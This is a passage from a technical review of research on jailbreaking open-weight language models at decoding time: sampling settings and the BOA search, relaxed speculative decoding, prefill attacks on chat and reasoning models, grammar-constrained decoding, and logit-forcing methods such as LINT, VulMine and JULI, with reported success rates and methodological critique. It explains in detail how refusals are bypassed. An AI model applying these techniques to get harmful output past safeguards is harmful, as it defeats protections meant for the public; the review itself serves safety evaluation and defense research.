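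Suppose the first ten tokens of a typical answer have a combined probability of 0.01, and $\epsilon$ is $10^{-4}$. The threshold for ten tokens is then $10^{-6}$. If a harmful answer's first token has a probability of 0.001 and its next nine have a combined probability of 0.01, all ten have a combined probability of $10^{-5}$. The answer therefore passes, although ordinary sampling would pick its first token only about once in a thousand tries.

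Checking every path is impossible. With top-k set to 10, a 20-token answer has up to $10^{20}$ possible versions. The search program that Lin and colleagues wrote, BOA, works in two phases:

1. It samples ten answers in the ordinary way and stops if one is harmful and likely enough.
2. If none is, it keeps a queue of partial answers ranked by promise. It takes the best one, extends it with each token that the decoder setting and the threshold allow, and ranks the results.

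To rank a partial answer, BOA generates several continuations, has a judge model score each one, and averages the scores. It picks the first 20 tokens of an answer at random from the permitted tokens, ignoring their probabilities, because following them would lead back to a refusal. After that it follows the model's probabilities to keep the text coherent. The design is based on the assumption that alignment is shallow.

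They ran BOA on 128 harmful prompts with a limit of ten minutes per prompt. At each model's default settings and $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$, it found harmful answers to 95.3% of the prompts for Vicuna, 34.4% for Gemma 3 (4B), 24.2% for Llama 3.1 (8B), 21.1% for Qwen 3 (8B) and 7.0% for Llama 2 (7B). Plain sampling that processed the same number of tokens found harmful answers to 11.7% for Llama 3.1, 14.1% for Qwen 3 and 32.0% for Gemma 3, where BOA did only slightly better.

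The choice between top-p and top-k made a much larger difference. On Llama 3.1 (8B), BOA's discovery rate was 24.2% with top-p, the model's default, and over 90% with top-k for every value of $k$ tested. When the refusal token dominates, as in the two-token example, top-p discards the compliant token, so it can never be sampled, while top-k can keep it available however unlikely it is.

A discovery rate of 90% means that at least one harmful answer exists above the threshold for 90% of the prompts, not that 90% of answers under top-k are harmful. Most users would never see those harmful answers. Under Lin and colleagues' definition, $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$ allows an answer whose exact text is up to 10,000 times less likely than a typical answer's exact text. Any particular long text is already extremely unlikely, so their description of such an answer as one that may appear once in 10,000 generations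 is loose.

They also found that 30 of the 128 prompts were safe on Llama 3.1 at its default settings but vulnerable once those settings changed. They take this as support for Huang and colleagues' hypothesis that developers' safety training overfits to the default decoder. But BOA ran out of time on 69.5% of the prompts for this model, so "safe at the default settings" often means only that a ten-minute search found nothing. By subtraction, it completed its search without finding a harmful answer for only about 8 of the 128 prompts. Overfitting also isn't needed to explain the result, because top-p would hide unlikely tokens whatever settings the developer had used in training.

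The results also depend on the judge. Lin and colleagues compared five ways of judging on Llama 2 and chose a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, because it gave the highest discovery rate, 70%, against 52.6% for a larger model in the same family. But a judge that mislabeled harmless answers as harmful would also produce a high rate. The comparison between top-p and top-k is more reliable than the absolute figures because the same judge scored both.

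### Relaxed speculative decoding

Operators can also weaken refusals without touching temperature, top-k or top-p, by making the model faster. Speculative decoding uses a small draft model to propose the next few tokens, which the large target model then checks in a single pass. In the standard version, if the draft model gives a token probability $p$ and the target gives it probability $q$, the decoder accepts the token with probability

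$$\alpha = \min\left(1, \frac{q}{p}\right)$$

When speculative decoding rejects a token, it draws a replacement from the tokens that the target model favors more than the draft model does. The output then has exactly the same probabilities as if the target model had generated it alone. Relaxed versions accept more of the draft model's tokens to gain speed, in one case by adding a constant to $q/p$.

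Suppose the target model gives the compliant opening a probability of 0.018, as in the two-token example, but the draft model gives it 0.6. The standard rule accepts the opening with probability 0.018/0.6, or 3%, so it appears in 0.6 × 0.03 = 1.8% of answers, exactly the target's rate. If the relaxed rule adds 0.3 to the acceptance probability, raising it to 33%, the opening appears in about 20% of answers.

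Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this on six relaxed methods in *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*. They paired small draft models with 8-billion-parameter targets from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, and tested jailbreaks, prompt injection (planting instructions in text a model reads), programming and mathematics. For each task, they calculated how much of the target's advantage over the draft model survived, where 1 means the method performed as well as the target and 0 means it performed the same as the draft.

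| Target model | Security tasks | Programming and mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.744 | 0.905 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.719 | 0.866 |

The reported figures imply that jailbreak success on Qwen3-8B rose from 10.5% to about 26% on average, while its accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 93% to about 90%. For the Llama model, jailbreak success rose from 8.5% to about 34%. Security often declined once the decoder accepted around 30% of the draft model's tokens, whereas for several methods the programming and mathematics scores held up until about 70%, so an operator who checked only ordinary benchmarks would have seen little wrong.

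These tests ran at temperature 0, so random sampling can't explain the loss. The cause is the draft model, which is much worse at refusing. Qwen3-0.6B resisted only 19.5% of the jailbreaks, against 89.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Its influence weakened refusals most at the start of the answer. When Zhang and colleagues applied the strict rule to the first token alone, Qwen3 recovered 0.27 on the jailbreak scale. Llama 3 recovered only 0.04 from one token but 0.32 from four. These results are good evidence for shallow alignment from a different kind of experiment, and they suggest that the depth of refusal varies between model families.

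Standard speculative decoding largely avoided the problem, as theory predicts. The retained share on jailbreaks was 1.02 for Qwen3 and 0.91 for Llama 3. The risk comes from relaxing the check, which several widely used serving programs allow.

### Safety tests at a single setting

Many published safety results come from a single decoder setting. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, tested 32 open models with 4.6 million model calls and kept each model at its suggested sampling settings. This gives a reasonable estimate of what ordinary users will encounter, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can choose other settings.

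Default settings also make models harder to compare than they seem. Two models with identical logits can differ in how safe they look if their sampling settings differ. Lin and colleagues list a temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.9 for Llama 3.1, and a temperature of 1.0, top-p of 0.95 and top-k of 64 for Gemma 3. Suppose two models both give the refusal token a lead of 2.5 logits over a single compliant token. Under the Llama settings, the refusal token has a probability of about 0.985, so top-p removes the compliant token. Under the Gemma settings, the refusal token has a probability of about 0.924, so the compliant token survives with a probability of about 0.076.

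Studies of prompt attacks have the same problem. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* notes that the original tests of three common attacks used temperatures of 1.0, 0.7 and 0, so their published success rates aren't directly comparable. Greedy tests tend to make models look safer than they are. Lin and colleagues tested adversarial prompts that one attack had produced for Qwen 3, and found harmful answers to 13.3% of them with greedy decoding and 46.9% with BOA.

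Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion by adding repeated sampling to five existing prompt attacks on four open-weight models, two of which had extra defenses. With total computation held equal, shifting some of it from improving the prompt to sampling more answers raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points. Sampling could also change which models looked safest, which matters more to anyone using such tests to choose a model.

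If a tester samples 50 answers to a request and none is harmful, the true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A single harmless answer is almost no evidence against a 2% rate, and at that rate an attacker with 50 tries would succeed more often than not.

A better test would report the success rate for single answers at each of several settings, along with the number of samples behind any "at least one" figure. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* recommends routinely testing models across a range of temperatures. Lin and colleagues recommend testing under both top-p and top-k, because top-p shows how strongly the model favors refusal and top-k shows the less likely answers behind the refusal. A model can do well on such a test. Lin and colleagues also ran BOA on a model hardened with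 latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave safely while an adversary disturbs its internal activations. BOA found no harmful answers at the default settings, and with top-k it found them for only 3 of the 128 prompts.

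## What happens when an attacker writes the start of the answer?

Changing the temperature or top-p makes a compliant opening more likely, but the attacker still has to sample until one appears. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the opening, which takes no search and very little computation.

### Fixing the first k tokens

The attacker fixes the first $k$ tokens, and Struppek and colleagues write the first token that the model contributes as

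$$y_{k+1} \sim P_M(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k})$$

where $x$ is the request, $\hat{y}_{1:k}$ is the attacker's text, and $P_M$ is the model's distribution over next tokens. Generation then proceeds as usual. The model's probabilities for the first $k$ tokens, where Qi and colleagues found most of the effect of safety training, no longer matter, however strongly they favour a refusal. What counts is whether the model turns back at token $k+1$ or later, and models differ widely in how often they do.

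### The first results, 2023 and 2024

Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of this attack in *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks*. They pointed out that earlier jailbreak research had assumed an attacker could edit only the user's message, but someone who has downloaded the model can also write the start of the answer.

One experiment compared three conditions, using 485 harmful requests from AdvBench and chat models from the Llama 2 and Vicuna families. In the first, the model answered normally. In the second, the answer began with a sentence of agreement. In the third, a helper model with no safety training extended the agreement by a few words, so that the answer seemed to have already started giving the requested content.

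| Start of the answer | Llama 2 (7B), human rating | Llama 2 (13B), judge model | Vicuna (7B), judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the model | 0.4% | 0.0% | 6.4% |
| Agreement only | 35.3% | 22.9% | 85.4% |
| Agreement and first words of content | 90.9% | 51.1% | 85.6% |

Vicuna had little safety training, and an opening that only agreed to the request was enough to make it comply. Llama 2 still refused about two times in three after such an opening, but rarely when the opening also began the requested content. The helper model wrote these extended openings in about a second per request, while methods that search for an adversarial prompt can take an hour or two.

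The ratings should be treated with some caution, because a single author did the human rating and counted an answer as harmful even if the model changed course after giving some of the content. On the smaller Llama 2, the judge model, Meta's Llama Guard, rated the attack successful 66.2% of the time, compared with 90.9% for the human rater. Vega and colleagues also noticed that some successful answers were very general or possibly wrong, and they left quality for others to measure.

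Other work from the period also found that a forced start was often not enough. *Make Them Spill the Beans!* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) reports that forcing Llama 2 only at the start of its answer gave harmful answers to only 26 of 50 questions, because the model often recovered partway through. In 2024, the company Haize Labs demonstrated prefills on Llama 3, but the model might still refuse if the prefill was too short, according to The Decoder's *A simple trick makes Meta's Llama 3 model go rogue*. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) used prefills against Anthropic's closed Claude models, whose interface accepted them at the time.

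Each of these studies covered a few models and one or two kinds of prefill. They left open whether newer safety training had fixed the problem, and whether weak results occurred because the model was robust or because the prefill was poor.

### The FAR.AI study

Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine of FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute, published the largest test of prefills, covering 50 models, in February 2026. Their main set of requests was ClearHarm, 179 unambiguously harmful questions that focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

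Most of the 23 kinds of prefill were new, and none imitated the habits of a particular model. For 20 of the kinds, an "uncensored" version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote five variants of each for every request. Simple programs produced the other three kinds by altering text that Gemma had written. This gave 115 prefills per request, or about 20,600 attempts per model across all requests. The models ran at their default temperature, top-k and top-p, so the results were not due to unusual sampling settings.

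Let $S(r,a)$ be 1 if at least one of the five variants of strategy $a$ succeeded on request $r$ according to both judge models, and 0 otherwise. With $N$ requests, the two headline measures are

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{best}} = \max_{a} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r} S(r,a) \qquad\qquad \text{ASR}_{\text{any}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r} \max_{a} S(r,a)$$

The best-strategy rate is the success rate of the single strategy that did best over all the requests. The any-strategy rate allows a different strategy for each request. Suppose there are ten requests, and one strategy works on the first seven while another works on the last seven. The best-strategy rate is 70%, and the any-strategy rate is 100%. Even the best-strategy rate allows five tries per request, and the best strategy is chosen after the results are known, so neither rate is the chance that one prefill works on a single try.

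On the large recent models, the best single strategy succeeded on 74% of requests for Z.ai's GLM-4.7 and on over 90% for Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS and the Instruct version of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next. The GPT-OSS figure comes from an attack that bypassed the model's reasoning. When attackers could try every strategy, success approached 100% for nearly every model. The main exception was the Thinking version of Qwen3-Next, where the best strategy succeeded on about 32% of requests and all of them together on 75%.

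How much of this the prefill caused depends on the model. In the baseline of 115 plain repetitions, the updated DeepSeek-R1 had already reached 83%, so prefills could add at most 17 points. Most of the Llama 3 and Llama 4 models also gave way often under plain repetition. Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next refused most reliably without a prefill, and on them nearly all of the success is the attack's doing. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), which borrows the 23 strategies to test defences, builds this correction into its measure:

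$$\text{PAR} = P(\text{comply} \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k}) - P(\text{comply} \mid x)$$

This measure is the increase in the share of requests a model complies with under attack. A model that goes from 80% to 90% scores 10 points, the same as one that goes from 0% to 10%. Readers need both compliance rates to see how unsafe the model was without the attack.

### Which openings work

Across six representative models, starting the answer with a generic statement of agreement succeeded on 19.6% of requests, while agreement that named the particular request succeeded on 47.1%. The three best strategies averaged between 67% and 74%. They were more elaborate than agreement and gave the model a context in which an answer on that topic seemed appropriate. Strategies that scrambled the text or broke it up with distractions mostly failed.

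One would expect that ordering if the model is mainly predicting a plausible continuation. Many sentences can plausibly follow a vague "yes", including one that takes it back, but fewer can follow text about the topic itself. Vega and colleagues had seen the same gap in 2023 between agreement alone and agreement with some content.

Testing a model with one stock phrase reveals little about its robustness. Some strategies that worked well on one model worked poorly on another. A developer who tried only generic agreement would have seen about four in five attempts fail on models that other prefills broke almost every time.

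Larger models were no safer. Within most families, the any-strategy rate was about the same at every size, and in the Qwen3-2507 Thinking family the larger models were more vulnerable. In 2023 the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 had been more resistant than the 7-billion-parameter one, but the wider comparison did not show the same pattern. Li, Zhen and colleagues at Huawei also found no consistent relation between size and safety in the 32 open models they tested against several types of attack. Gemma 3 got safer with size, while the GPT-OSS, Qwen and Llama families got less safe.

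The Huawei team also ran the cleanest test of why the start of the answer matters. For each request, they wrote a passage that imitated a model reasoning its way towards compliance. They placed the same passage either at the end of the user's message or at the beginning of the model's answer. The two inputs differ only in whether the passage comes before or after the marker tokens.

| Position of the passage | Rise in success, reasoning off | Rise in success, reasoning on |
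|---|---|---|
| End of the user's message | 5.0 points | 2.8 points |
| Start of the model's answer | 41.4 points | 34.6 points |

With reasoning off, the second position raised the average success rate to about 3.4 times its starting level. On Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, an open model from ByteDance, the success rate for one set of requests rose from 0.6% to 96.5%. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to training data. They argue that models learn to judge what a user writes because developers train them on harmful text in the user's turn followed by a refusal, but that developers rarely train models to judge text in their own turn. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that training examples almost never begin a harmful answer and then stop.

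Both studies have limits that make their exact figures less certain. Struppek and colleagues used mostly general questions that need little reasoning, relied on automated judges, and did not check whether the harmful answers were correct. A manual inspection found a few misjudged answers in each direction. The two teams used different requests, judges and numbers of attempts, so their percentages are not comparable, but their main findings agree.

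### Reasoning models

An attacker can write the start of a reasoning model's reasoning or the start of its final answer. Struppek and colleagues mostly wrote the start of the reasoning. On DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, a successful attack typically led the model to write the harmful material in its reasoning and then refuse in its answer. The researchers counted these as successes, which is right for an open-weight model because the person running it can read the reasoning and ignore the refusal. A hosted service that hides the reasoning would have shown the user only the refusal.

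In the Huawei results for nine reasoning models attacked with the stronger version of the passage, the reasoning was harmful for 26.0% of requests on average and the final answer for 16.6%. At least one of the two was harmful for 32.5%. The models often gave a safe answer after harmful reasoning, but they sometimes gave a harmful answer after reasoning that the judge had rated safe.

GPT-OSS-120B, the larger of OpenAI's two open-weight models, resisted much better at the first stage. With all the strategies available, prefills in its reasoning succeeded on 25% of the requests. The model usually explained briefly why it couldn't help and then refused. In the Huawei tests, the same model in its fuller reasoning mode gave harmful answers to none of the AdvBench requests, even under the stronger attack, compared with 35.2% when it reasoned little or not at all.

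But this resistance depended on the model doing its own reasoning, which someone running it locally can prevent. When Struppek and colleagues made the model skip that stage, at least one prefill worked on 99% or more of the requests, for both sizes of GPT-OSS. Skipping it also lowered the model's accuracy on mathematics problems. Without skipping the reasoning, a single strategy tailored to how the model reasons worked on 92.2% of requests. On Qwen3-Next Thinking, the other model that resisted well, a tailored strategy worked on 54.8%, and on 83.8% when the researchers also shortened the reasoning.

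The tailored results matter most for judging the apparent progress. The researchers spent little effort on tailoring, and the 23 general strategies were designed without regard to any model. A model that does well against the general set might be robust, or its format might just differ from the formats the set suits. GPT-OSS and Qwen3-Next Thinking lost much of their advantage once the prefills were tailored to how each model normally writes. Some of the advantage was real, since the general prefills that broke almost every other model failed against Qwen3-Next Thinking on a quarter of the requests.

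Brůna, Bridges and Ek (2026), in *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel*, separated the effect of planted reasoning from that of a planted opening to the answer. They sent 100 AdvBench requests to three models released between October 2025 and April 2026. An older uncensored model wrote a complete harmful chain of reasoning for each request. They tested each request under six conditions, with or without this reasoning, and with no prefill at the start of the answer, the same prefill used for every request, or a prefill specific to that request.

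| What the attacker planted | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Reasoning only | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Generic opening | 78% | 19% | 1% |
| Request-specific opening | 83% | 56% | 1% |
| Reasoning and generic opening | 99% | 65% | 1% |
| Reasoning and request-specific opening | 97% | 76% | 0% |

Planted reasoning did nothing by itself, but it made an opening far more effective. On DeepSeek V4 Flash, the only one of the three models with downloadable weights, adding it more than tripled the success of the generic opening. Brůna and colleagues suggest that the reasoning fails alone because it ends on a finished thought, which many sentences could follow, including a refusal, while an unfinished opening leaves fewer options. They haven't tested this directly.

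This result seems to conflict with FAR.AI's finding that prefills in the reasoning stage work well, probably because the two teams counted different things. In the FAR.AI attacks, the model continued the reasoning itself, and the harmful content was in what it added. Brůna and colleagues supplied the complete reasoning and judged only what came after it. By that measure, many of FAR.AI's successes might also have been failures, because they ended in a refusal. The result is also a reason not to generalise from the small distilled model in which one opening sentence determined whether the model complied, since a whole chain of hostile reasoning had no such effect on these three models.

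The figures come from a single benchmark and a single judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash itself. One of the researchers re-scored 100 answers by hand and agreed with the judge on 92.

The attacks never succeeded more than 1% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, though in up to 8% of cases it began to answer and then broke off. Brůna and colleagues take this as proof that developers can solve the problem, and suggest that the model may recognise text it did not write. They may be right, but Anthropic hosts the model and users can't turn its safeguards off, so outside testers can't tell whether the resistance comes from training or from a filter around the model. Only resistance from training would protect an open-weight model, because a download doesn't include the developer's filters.

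The Huawei team's tests of closed models call for similar caution. Their prefills raised attack success on AdvBench from 1.5% to 75.8% for Gemini 3 Pro and left GPT-5.2 at 0.2%. But Brůna and colleagues note that OpenAI's interface ignores an answer that the user has started, so the GPT-5.2 result reflects the interface. The weights might behave quite differently if someone could run them. Brůna and colleagues also found that Google's main Gemini 3 interface no longer accepted prefills, while a second one, kept for compatibility with other software, still did. They reported their findings to the providers in May 2026.

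### What the model registers

Two studies of models' internal activations suggest that a model under a prefill attack still represents a harmful request as harmful. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found that it does so just as strongly as for requests it refuses. When the researchers blocked the early part of the answer from attending to the prefill, refusals rose by 21 percentage points, whereas blocking the same amount of attention to other text had no such effect.

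They then repeated the test on a base model, which has no safety training to suppress, and its harmful continuation collapsed in the same way. So the prefill seems to work through the model's ordinary tendency to continue a text, not by switching off a special safety mechanism. Lyu and colleagues had proposed the same tendency as the reason training changes later tokens so little. The attacked model can also still refuse. It did so 74% of the time when the researchers copied the internal state of a refusing model back into it.

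*J-Anchor* (2026) finds that the internal signal for refusal weakens much faster over the course of the prefill than the signal for harmfulness. In attacks that fail, the refusal signal recovers more strongly than in attacks that succeed. The models that resist prefills may therefore be the ones that can recover this signal after a hostile start, which is a different ability from starting with a refusal.

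### When the required format leaves no room for a refusal

A prefill fixes the start of an answer and then leaves the model free. An operator can also leave the start open and restrict the form of the whole answer. The everyday practice of forbidding tokens that would break a data format, known as grammar-constrained decoding, does this for programming languages too. At each step the decoder works out the set $V_G$ of tokens that could still lead to a valid text, sets the probability of everything else to zero, and rescales:

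$$P_M^G(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{P_M(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \cdot \mathbb{1}[y_t \in V_G]}{\sum_{v \in V_G} P_M(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $G$ is the grammar, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 for an allowed token and 0 for any other. In the two-token example, the refusal has a probability of 0.982 and the compliant opening 0.018. Suppose the compliant token can begin a program and the refusal, an English sentence, can't. The compliant token then has a rescaled probability of 0.018/0.018, or 1. The result doesn't depend on how much more probable the refusal was, because the decoder has removed it.

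Zhang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, tested this on 502 requests for malicious software. They used the standard Python grammar, with nothing adversarial in it, and left the requests unchanged. They tested ten models, five that they ran themselves and five that they accessed through commercial services. A judge model decided whether each answer was harmful and, more strictly, whether the code did what the request asked for.

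| Models | Harmful, ordinary decoding | Harmful, Python grammar | Does what was asked, ordinary decoding | Does what was asked, Python grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five run locally | 54.9% | 81.8% | 36.6% | 54.6% |
| Five through services | 22.0% | 67.4% | 11.0% | 36.6% |

The service models had refused more requests at first, and their harmful rates rose more. The harmful rate of GPT-OSS-120B, which had resisted prefills in its reasoning, rose from 14.8% to 66.3% on one of the two sets of requests. The local models started from a high rate because several of them wrote much of this code when simply asked. The effect was also uneven. On Llama 3 (8B), the harmful rate barely moved on one set, from 60.3% to 63.4%, and on the other set the share of code that did what was requested fell from 34.0% to 27.0%.

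The stricter columns measure danger better, and they show a smaller rise. A model forced to write code will produce something that looks like code, and a judge may count it as harmful even when it would be useless to an attacker. The judge agreed with a human on 87 of 100 sampled answers for the looser measure and 85 for the stricter one.

A model can still refuse under a grammar, because a valid program can contain a comment that declines the request or can do nothing at all. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini often wrote an empty placeholder statement, which kept their rates near 50%. Removing that safe option from the grammar raised GPT-5's rate on one set of requests from 55.5% to 70.3%.

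A model trained to switch to a refusal late in an answer could recover from a prefill, but a grammar that excludes plain language prevents it from refusing in words at any point. Shallow alignment therefore does not fully explain the grammar attack. Zhang and colleagues gave three models extra training in refusing in plain language, with uneven results. The attack's success rate under the grammar fell by 20 and 39 points on two general models, but only from 83.1% to 77.4% on a Qwen2.5 model specialised for programming. When they also trained the models to write varied, harmless code whenever the grammar ruled out plain language, the success rate fell below 8% on all three.

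## Can a refused answer be recovered from low-ranked tokens?

Someone has to write the words of a prefill, and the model may still refuse after them. Another group of attacks uses the model's own words. When a model refuses, its refusal is only the top-ranked of thousands of possible continuations, and a compliant one often ranks lower. The attacker searches for that continuation, forces its first token, and can repeat this wherever the answer later turns into a refusal.

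### Forcing a token

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models*, described the basic operation, which adds a large number to one token's logit:

$$z'_{h+k} = z_{h+k} + \delta \cdot m_t$$

Here $z_{h+k}$ is the list of logits for the $k$-th token of the answer, $m_t$ is 1 for the chosen token $t$ and 0 for every other token, and $\delta$ is the number added to the chosen token's logit. In the two-token example, adding 10 raises the compliant token's logit from 2 to 12, while the refusal token's logit stays at 6, so the decoder picks the compliant token more than 99% of the time.

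One attack first forces the model to open with agreement, as a prefill would. When the model is then about to produce a word from a short list of negative words, the attack forces the opposite word instead. On four open models with six or seven billion parameters, a judge model rated 69% to 91% of the answers to AdvBench requests as harmful.

Swapping words can make an answer false. If the decoder replaces the model's "illegal" with "legal", the claim comes from the attacker's word list, not from anything the model learned.

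### How LINT finds the words

A different team, Zhang, Shen and colleagues at Purdue University, replaced the word list with a search over whole sentences. They called the method LINT, short for "LLM interrogation". It works in a loop:

1. The attacker sends the request unchanged, and the model refuses.
2. Where the refusal begins, the program takes up to 1,000 of the model's most likely tokens, makes each one the start of a new sentence, and lets the model finish all the sentences.
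3. A second model ranks the sentences. The program keeps the best one, and the target model continues from there.
4. If the answer later turns away from the request, the program finds the sentence where it turns, discards everything from that point on, and goes back to step 2.

Suppose the token that opens a compliant sentence ranks 250th, with a probability of 0.00001. Ordinary sampling would pick it about once in 100,000 tries, but LINT tries it in the first round. The jailbreak oracle also searches, but unlike LINT, it only accepts answers above a probability threshold.

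Step 3 is harder than it looks. Discarding every sentence that contains refusal words and keeping the most likely one left can fail, because a model can decline without using any of those words. Asked for ways to bully a child, it might reply that treating children well is important, which passes the filter. The filter would also reject a cruel sentence that opens with a sarcastic "I am sorry". A classifier trained to spot toxic text can miss a harmful set of instructions because the first step may be harmless by itself.

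LINT therefore borrows a test from linguistics called textual entailment, which asks whether someone who read a text $T$ would generally conclude that a hypothesis $H$ is likely true. The hypothesis is that one person is showing another how to do the thing requested, and the text is that person saying the candidate sentence. With $\mathcal{E}$ as the degree of entailment, from 0 to 1, LINT picks

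$$k^{*} = \arg\max_{k}\; \mathcal{E}(H_x, T_k)$$

where $x$ is the request and $k$ runs over the candidate sentences. A refusal gives the hypothesis little support however politely the model phrases it, while a harmless first step gives it a lot. The ranking model learned from general text, so the attacker needs no examples of harmful answers.

Step 4 also requires judging sentences in context. In one of the team's examples, an answer spends two sentences recommending chocolate as a treat for dogs, then warns that it is toxic to them. LINT looks for the earliest sentence $i$ where sentences 1 to $i-1$ are harmful when taken together and everything from $i$ onwards is harmless. The target model makes these judgements in a fresh conversation. Among the three sizes of Llama 2, each model did this best for its own answers. The target model's ability to recognise harmful text, which safety training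 relies on, therefore helps the attacker decide where to intervene.

Unlike a prefill, LINT can act at any sentence and needs no text written in advance, but it uses far more computation. Trying 1,000 candidate sentences of about 20 tokens each means generating about 20,000 tokens at every intervention and discarding nearly all of them.

### What the 92% depends on

The team tested LINT on seven open models and three commercial ones, using 50 harmful questions from a 2023 competition. On the five general-purpose open models, from the Llama 2, Vicuna and Yi families, it got a high-quality harmful answer to 92% of the questions in one attempt and to 98% in at least one of five attempts. It needed an average of 2.76 forced choices per question. These were most common at the first token, and the later ones were spread fairly evenly across the rest of the answer. Between forced choices, the models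 typically generated 74 to 90 tokens on their own.

The paper's summary compares the 92% with 62% for earlier jailbreaks, but the 62% comes from one method on one model, Llama 2 (70B). On that model, the team compared LINT with simpler versions of itself and with two prompt attacks, GPTFuzzer and GCG. GPTFuzzer rewrites jailbreak prompts written by people, and GCG is the suffix search mentioned earlier.

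| Method | One attempt | Five attempts | Average time to a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer | 50% | 92% | 1,093 seconds |
| GCG | 62% | 92% | 2,111 seconds |
| LINT | 94% | 100% | 229 seconds |
| LINT with a word filter | 28% | 60% | 296 seconds |
| LINT with a toxicity classifier | 68% | 96% | 510 seconds |
| LINT, forcing only the first token | 52% | 52% | 40 seconds |

LINT beats the prompt attacks by a wide margin when each method gets one attempt, but by a small margin when each gets five. It is about five to nine times faster in this comparison, below the summary's figure of 10 to 20 times. The word filter did poorly. It tends to stop at the first sentence that sounds acceptable, which is often another refusal. When it did succeed, the lowest-ranked token it had used was on average about the 8th most likely, compared with about the 247th for LINT.

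The success rates rest on the researchers' own judgement. LINT's loop ends only when the answer looks harmful, so it succeeded on every question according to the automatic classifiers. The researchers then spent over 80 hours comparing the answers with reference answers for relevance, completeness and clarity. They did not hold the prompt attacks to the clarity standard, which if anything favours those attacks, but grading their own method could still have biased the results.

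The rates also depend on how many candidate tokens the attacker can see. The three commercial models, all from OpenAI, revealed only the top five at each step, and LINT succeeded on 76%, 76% and 46% of the questions. With the same restriction, its rate on Llama 2 (70B) fell from 94% to 8%. Adding an agreeing opening raised it to 66%.

### Token-level manipulation without a loop

*Uncovering Logit Suppression Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety Alignment* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces VulMine, a tool that combines the two approaches at the start of the answer. VulMine forces the model to begin by agreeing to the specific request. For the next few positions, it sets the logits of refusal tokens to minus infinity and picks at random among the likely tokens that remain. It builds many such openings, ranks them with a small trained model, and generates full answers until a judge model accepts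 one.

On AdvBench, VulMine succeeded on an average of 95.7% of requests across five open models, including Llama 3 (8B), compared with 4.9% for the plain question. These figures count a request as a success if at least one attempt worked, as the repeated-sampling figures do. On Llama 2 (7B), the rate was 95.9% with both parts of the attack, 37.7% with the forced opening alone, and 17.5% with the banned words and random picks alone.

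The low figure for the second part agrees with LINT's result for word filters, which also came from a Llama 2 model. But on Llama 3 (8B), the banned words and random picks alone succeeded on 94.9% of requests. Li, Liu and colleagues found that 99% of refusals fit one of four stock patterns in their first ten tokens, so banning the usual words at the start of an answer can work well, at least on some models.

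### JULI

LINT judges whole sentences with a separate model, which makes it slow. Wang, Hu and Wagner (2025), in *JULI*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, trained a small network to make the adjustment directly. The network, BiasNet, takes the target model's log probabilities for the next token and returns a correction for every token in the vocabulary:

$$\log \tilde{p}(x_n) = \log p(x_n) + F_\theta(\log p(x_n))$$

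$p$ is the target model's distribution, $F_\theta$ is BiasNet, and the decoder rescales $\tilde{p}$ and samples from it. In the two-token example, the compliant opening trails the refusal by 4 in log probability. A correction of 5 in its favour puts it ahead by 1 and raises its probability from 1.8% to 73%.

BiasNet has less than 1% as many trainable parameters as the target model. The researchers trained it on 100 harmful questions and their answers, adjusting it until the corrected probabilities favoured the next token of each answer. The target model's weights do not change.

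They scored the answers with a reward model and with a GPT model that rated harmfulness from 1 to 5. They found that both scores tended to reward answers that merely agreed or were gibberish, so they added a third, the Harmful Info Score, which runs from 0 to 5 and puts more weight on useful content. On 120 answers that two of the researchers also rated, it matched the human ratings much better than the GPT harmfulness score did (a Cohen's kappa of 0.53 against 0.20, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The two human raters' kappa with each other was only 0.56.

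Average Harmful Info Scores on AdvBench were as follows.

| Target model | No attack | LINT | JULI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 0.04 | 2.22 | 3.50 |
| Llama 3 (3B) | 0.21 | 2.16 | 3.68 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.39 | 2.25 | 3.44 |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5B) | 2.14 | 3.13 | 3.73 |

JULI took 0.71 seconds per answer on Llama 3 (8B), compared with 99.7 for LINT. JULI's average scores fall between 3 and 4. The scale defines a 3 as a direct but simple or incomplete answer that is unlikely to lead to severe consequences, and a 4 as an answer of practical use.

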